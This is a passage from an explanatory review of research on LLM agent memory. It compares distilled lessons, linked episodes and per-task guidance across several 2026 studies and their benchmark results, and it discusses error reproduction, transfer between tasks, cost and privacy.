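Zhao and colleagues also found that following lessons made agents fail some tasks they solved without them. On shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lessons distracted the agent from its goal in 45% of these failures. In 32%, the agent relied on assumptions that didn't match the page, and in 23% it jumped to a conclusion.

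In one case, a user asked about the refund for an order canceled in 2022. The agent cited a lesson against opening an order's details if the total was already visible, and it reported the total without checking further. The agent clearly followed the lesson, but it's less clear that the lesson caused a wrong answer, because the answer marked correct in the paper came from an order placed in 2023.

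The alterations also differ from the faults in real lessons. An agent can easily recognize symbols or a remark about art as useless, but a plausible lesson about the current task is harder to dismiss, so an agent that ignores nonsense may still follow bad advice. The printed example of a lesson with error codes is still mostly readable, so an agent that behaves as before may have understood the lesson rather than ignored it.

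None of this shows whether agents notice conditions, because the researchers never removed only the condition from a lesson. Other evidence is mixed. In Tang and colleagues' earlier diagnostic study, adding written conditions to free-form lessons reduced harm, so agents must have responded to at least some of the conditions. But Lee and colleagues found that some agents misread a sound lesson or applied it too broadly.

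Zhao and colleagues recommend making lessons specific to the task and supplying them when the agent needs them, instead of always placing them at the start. A precondition that software checks does some of this without relying on the agent's reading, but the software can also misjudge a situation.

The cache lesson may work better if its condition becomes a step. If the lesson tells the agent to list the running programs before deleting anything, the backup appears in the record of the current task. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced several Qwen models, and found that the record of the current task had the most influence in the later layers, while lessons had little. They made this estimate just before the agent's final action, so it could have missed a lesson's influence on earlier steps. A direct test would give agents the cache lesson with the condition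 written as a clause, as a step, or as a precondition checked by software, and count the ruined backups for each version.

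## Keeping the episode behind the lesson

The writer of a lesson can include only the conditions they recognized as important. If designers keep the whole episode with the lesson, an agent can recover what the lesson leaves out. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) recommends this because agents can then check a lesson's assumptions against the stored cases when a new task differs from the old one. In the cache example, an agent that doubted the nine-word lesson could open the original trajectory and find the list of running programs that came before the deletion.

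Storing the episode isn't enough. ReasoningBank stores trajectories too, but its agent never sees them. Designers also have to decide when an agent should read an old episode and in what form.

### Links from lessons to episodes

WikiTrace, built by Lee and colleagues, links every lesson to a diagnosis of the episode it came from and to the unchanged trajectory. After each training episode, a model that is told only whether the attempt succeeded writes the diagnosis and up to three lessons. The diagnosis lists the decisions that seem to have caused a failure, or the decisions that were necessary for a success and the observations that support this. Each lesson gives advice and describes when it does and doesn't apply. The system never merges or rewrites lessons, so some contradict each other.

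At the start of a new task, the agent receives all the lessons and a list of the three most similar earlier tasks. It can search the linked files with ordinary terminal commands, and its prompt tells it to look back in four situations:

- A lesson says what to do but not exactly how.
- A lesson comes from a failed attempt.
- Two lessons disagree.
- An action has just failed.

The prompt warns that the diagnosis of a failure is often wrong and that "Only the raw turns are certain." It forbids the agent from replaying an old episode and tells it to take only facts it can check against the current task.

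In one Minecraft crafting task, a lesson from a failed attempt ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. An agent whose lessons were linked to the original episodes opened the successful one, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no links followed the wrong lesson and failed.

### What the links added

Lee and colleagues compared WikiTrace with the same lessons without links, on the 821 tasks they had used to test the existing methods.

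| Memory | Average score | Regression (%) | Solved, of 172 tasks failed without memory | Failed, of 649 tasks solved without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons without links | 87.0 | 6.5 | 98 | 39 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5 | 113 | 26 |

The agent scored 79.5 without memory, so the lessons alone account for 7.5 of the 10.7 points that WikiTrace gained. Regression fell well below the 9.7% that occurred by chance when the researchers reran the agent without memory. Failures that the judge traced to wrong or out-of-scope lessons fell from 26 to 13, although misused lessons rose from 2 to 6.

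About half of the links' average advantage comes from the two sets of crafting tasks, where scores varied widely between trials. With a second model, GLM-5.3-flash, the links added 1.8 points on three test sets.

The links may not explain all of the improvement. The agent without them also had no instruction to look back, and most of its lessons had no label showing whether they came from a success or a failure. In the simulated households, science experiments and crafting tasks, WikiTrace's agent did better than the agent without links even in runs where it never opened an old episode. In those runs it also reported using 19–28% fewer lessons, possibly because the warnings and labels made it more selective.

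Across these simulations, the agent looked back in about 27% of runs, including 22% of runs on tasks it always solved without memory and 44% on tasks it never solved without memory. WikiTrace's lead was larger when the agent looked back, by 1.8 points on the easiest tasks and 4.1 on the hardest. But the agent chose when to look, so these runs may have differed in other ways. Allowing or blocking access at random would give a fairer estimate.

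Looking back was most useful after something had gone wrong. When a blocked action, an unexpected obstacle or a doubt about a lesson prompted the search, WikiTrace led by 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 when nothing had gone wrong. This pattern suits a crafting game, where a failed move does little harm, but not the cache example. There, the short lesson comes from a success, seems to give clear instructions and contradicts no other lesson, and the deletion itself will not fail, so none of the four situations arises before the agent ruins the backup. The agent might still look back as a precaution, since routine checks made up 38% of its searches, but a safer prompt would also require it to look back before any action it can't undo.

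### Guidance written for one task

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, go further and store no lessons at all. Their system, Anti-Persistence, keeps trajectories and outcomes, writes new guidance for each task, and discards it afterwards. The writer therefore knows something that the writer of a lesson doesn't. If *e* stands for an episode and *x* for the new task, then

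$$\text{lesson: } L = f(e) \qquad\qquad \text{fresh guidance: } g = f(e_1, \dots, e_5, x)$$

A model that writes a lesson has to guess which details later tasks will need. If the original episode is kept too, a model working on a new task can compare that task with the episode.

For each task, the system chooses one of four ways to use old episodes. It can show them to the agent directly, extract patterns of action from successes, draw up a broader strategy from successes, or write warnings based on failures. It chooses by looking up as many as ten similar past tasks and giving each method μ the score

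$$\hat{r}_\mu + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_\mu}}$$

Here *r̂* is the method's average result on those tasks, minus a small deduction for writing guidance. *N* is the number of tasks looked up, and *n* is how many of them used the method. The second term favours methods with little evidence. With ten tasks, it adds 0.76 to a method used once and 0.34 to one used five times.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks, with ten rounds of 50 training tasks each. The table shows the models' success rates, in percent, on separate test tasks.

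| Model and benchmark | Reflexion | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 46.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 22.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 87.3 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
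| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 33.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 50.0 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.5 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 52.9 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Anti-Persistence did best in seven of the nine cases. With Gemma, it lost to Reflexion on ALFWorld and to trajectories combined with lessons on ScienceWorld. Both losses were narrow, and so was its win with Llama on WebShop. Adding lessons to trajectories lowered success in seven cases.

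The researchers also tried storing the guidance for later tasks instead of discarding it. The success rate fell in all four comparisons, with the largest drop from 54.7% to 26.7% and the smallest from 96.0% to 92.7%. This is good evidence against keeping that guidance, but the system wrote it for one task, so it probably suited other tasks less well than an ordinary lesson would.

### How a fault can outlive its lesson

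Wang and colleagues suggest a further reason why stored lessons do harm, which they call error reproduction. A faulty lesson shapes an episode, and a model that later learns from that episode writes the same fault into a new lesson:

$$\text{old lesson} \longrightarrow \text{episode} \longrightarrow \text{new lesson}$$

Suppose an agent follows the short cache lesson, which leaves out the condition about backups. No backup happens to be running on the server, so the agent deletes the directory without checking and the task succeeds. The record of this episode contains no check, so a model that learns from it has no precaution to copy. Deleting the lesson later would not add the check to that record.

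Wang and colleagues break the process into three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the writer reads an episode shaped by a faulty lesson, α the chance that its new lesson is then faulty too, and η the chance that the system stores that lesson. The chance of storing a faulty lesson in this way is

$$q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, this is 18%. Anti-Persistence sets η to zero because it stores no lessons. Its temporary guidance can still shape trajectories that the system keeps, so faults can return through them.

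The evidence for this is only associational. The researchers marked a lesson as harmful if test episodes that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than those that didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a harmful ancestor were more often harmful than those without one, by as much as 55 percentage points. Task difficulty could produce the same pattern, because an agent will retrieve lessons about hard tasks, and their descendants, mainly when it faces hard tasks. The paper gives no group sizes, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't show that later lessons inherited any particular error.

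A controlled test would plant a known fault in one lesson, withhold that lesson from the writer, and count how often the fault reappears in lessons drawn from the resulting episodes. The paper's closest experiment planted faults but didn't measure whether they reappeared in new lessons. On 30 AppWorld tasks, an agent succeeded 40% of the time with correct procedures, 20% with incorrect ones and 23% with none.

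### A bowl that nobody washed

Complete records can mislead an agent too. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, had an agent learn one kind of task and then another, keeping its memory throughout. In ALFWorld, the first kind was to put an object somewhere, and the second was to clean an object and then put it somewhere. The agent stored either raw trajectories or bundles of about three short insights, and retrieved one item for each task. The researchers measured how experience with task *A* affected later performance on task *B*:

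$$\text{transfer} = \text{success on } B \text{ after learning } A \text{ and } B - \text{success on } B \text{ after learning only } B$$

The table shows the results when the easier task came first. BabyAI is a simulation in which an agent moves through rooms to find objects and open doors.

| Benchmark and memory | *B* only (%) | *A*, then *B* (%) | Transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, trajectories | 80.5 | 71.0 | −9.5 |
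| ALFWorld, insights | 65.5 | 72.0 | +6.5 |
| BabyAI, trajectories | 53.5 | 46.0 | −7.5 |
| BabyAI, insights | 46.0 | 55.0 | +9.0 |

Trajectories from the first task hurt performance on the second, while insights improved it. In ALFWorld, the trajectories did their harm on tasks that the agent couldn't solve without memory. In one of these, the agent had to put a clean bowl in the fridge. It retrieved a complete record of an earlier task that required putting a bowl away but not washing it. The agent then reasoned that a bowl on the dining table was probably clean, put it in the fridge unwashed, and failed.

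Hu and colleagues conclude that abstract insights are safer to reuse across tasks than trajectories. The transfer scores exaggerate the difference in ALFWorld, where the two kinds of memory ended almost level, at 71% and 72%. Insights gained more partly because they had started 15 points behind. The advantage of insights is clearer in BabyAI, where the agent scored slightly lower with trajectories than the 49% it scored without memory. When the harder task came first, the kind of memory made little difference to transfer.

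In another example, the insight recorded that the command to clean an object worked only once the agent had reached the sink. The agent given that insight succeeded, while the one given a raw trajectory put a towel in the sink, took it out again, and never gave the command. A good lesson can make such a condition easier to notice than a record of 20 to 50 turns does.

### Why the studies disagree

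Both studies found that trajectories can work better than written lessons. Trajectories beat lessons in seven of Wang and colleagues' nine cases, and when memory held only ALFWorld cleaning tasks, Hu and colleagues' agent did much better on such tasks with trajectories than with insights. But trajectories don't always do better, even within one kind of task. On the simpler ALFWorld tasks, which needed no cleaning, Hu and colleagues' agent succeeded 97% of the time with insights and 92% with trajectories. The studies disagree mainly about what happens when an agent finds an episode of the wrong kind.

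| Study | Acting model | How old episodes reach the agent | Relation between old and new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | It sees all lessons and opens episodes when it chooses | Mostly the same types of task, some with new rooms, items or apps |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next, Gemma-4-31B | Usually up to five similar episodes, shown directly or turned into guidance | A mixture of types from the same benchmark |
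| Hu and colleagues | Qwen-Plus | One item, chosen by matching words | One type of task followed by another |

Hu and colleagues' retrieval made mistakes likely. "Put a bowl in the fridge" and "put a clean bowl in the fridge" share most of their words, and the agent saw only one episode at a time, so it couldn't compare that episode with another. Their memory also included failed attempts. The results come from two runs with one model on one pair of tasks in each simulation, so they show that raw episodes can cause this kind of harm but not that they usually do.

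Zhao and colleagues found that agents also respond more strongly to episodes than to lessons. This makes episodes more helpful than lessons when they are relevant, but more dangerous when they are misleading.

*Beyond Retrieval* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 2,391 tasks on websites, in office software and in simulated apps. For each task, the agent received the same old episode either in full or as a short note written for the new task. The note listed the steps that still applied, the values to look up again, the conditions for using the old method, and what to check at the end. The agent succeeded in 62.3% of tasks with the note and 51.6% with the full episode. Full episodes helped much less as they became longer or as more details changed.

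This supports writing guidance late, as Anti-Persistence does. However, Li and colleagues made their new tasks by changing names, dates and other values but not the procedure, which favours a note that preserves the procedure. Their tests did not cover cases like the unwashed bowl, which needed an extra step.

### The costs of keeping episodes

Reading old episodes takes time and money. WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as the same lessons without links. Li and colleagues' notes used 48.9% fewer tokens than full trajectories, even including the tokens used to write them. Anti-Persistence made slightly fewer calls to the model than trajectory memory did, 9.3 per task against 9.5, but the number of calls doesn't show how much text each one contains.

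WikiTrace's prompt also grows with its memory. Fifty training episodes produce up to 150 lessons, and the agent reads all of them. Ten thousand episodes would produce up to 30,000 lessons, and the system would have to choose which ones the agent reads, a problem Lee and colleagues leave open.

Retrieving more episodes doesn't always help. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on ALFWorld, Anti-Persistence succeeded in 86.0% of tasks when it retrieved one episode at a time, 96.0% with five and 91.3% with ten. A growing store can also make old experience harder to retrieve. When Hu and colleagues stored each BabyAI insight separately, success on the first task fell by ten points after the agent learned the second. The old entries were still in the store, but hundreds of near-identical new ones came up instead.

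Some records are also hard to interpret. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-term agent memory, typical logs don't record where a statement came from, when it was made or how far to trust it. An agent reading an undated trajectory can't tell whether backup software has been installed on the server since then.

Privacy is a stronger objection. Telling an agent to leave names and literal text out of its lessons makes them weaker evidence, but it also keeps customers' details out of memory, whereas a raw trajectory preserves everything the agent saw. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, found unclear retention periods and a gap between what agents store and what users can see. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes attacks that extracted private interactions from agents' memories. An agent can also combine details from several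 sessions to reveal a sensitive fact that none of them contains on its own. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests for this with 288 invented cases.

Users may therefore want an episode deleted, and a system that deletes it should also find the lessons drawn from it. Links like WikiTrace's would make those lessons easy to find, although deleting the lessons would not undo their influence on later episodes. Deleting only the episode would protect some of the user's privacy, but the agent could no longer check the lessons against it.

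### Hazards that never arose

An agent's records can't show a hazard that never arose. If the agent has worked only on servers without backups, its trajectories contain no check for backups, and neither links nor fresh guidance can recover that check. When a hazard is present in 1 task in 100, a memory with fifty episodes most likely contains no example of it.

An agent can still use such a record to see how little experience supports a lesson. If it finds a backup running, it could search its trajectories for "backup", find nothing, and infer that nobody has tried the deletion under these conditions. It could not infer that from the lesson alone. But it has to notice the backup, or think to look for one, before it can search.
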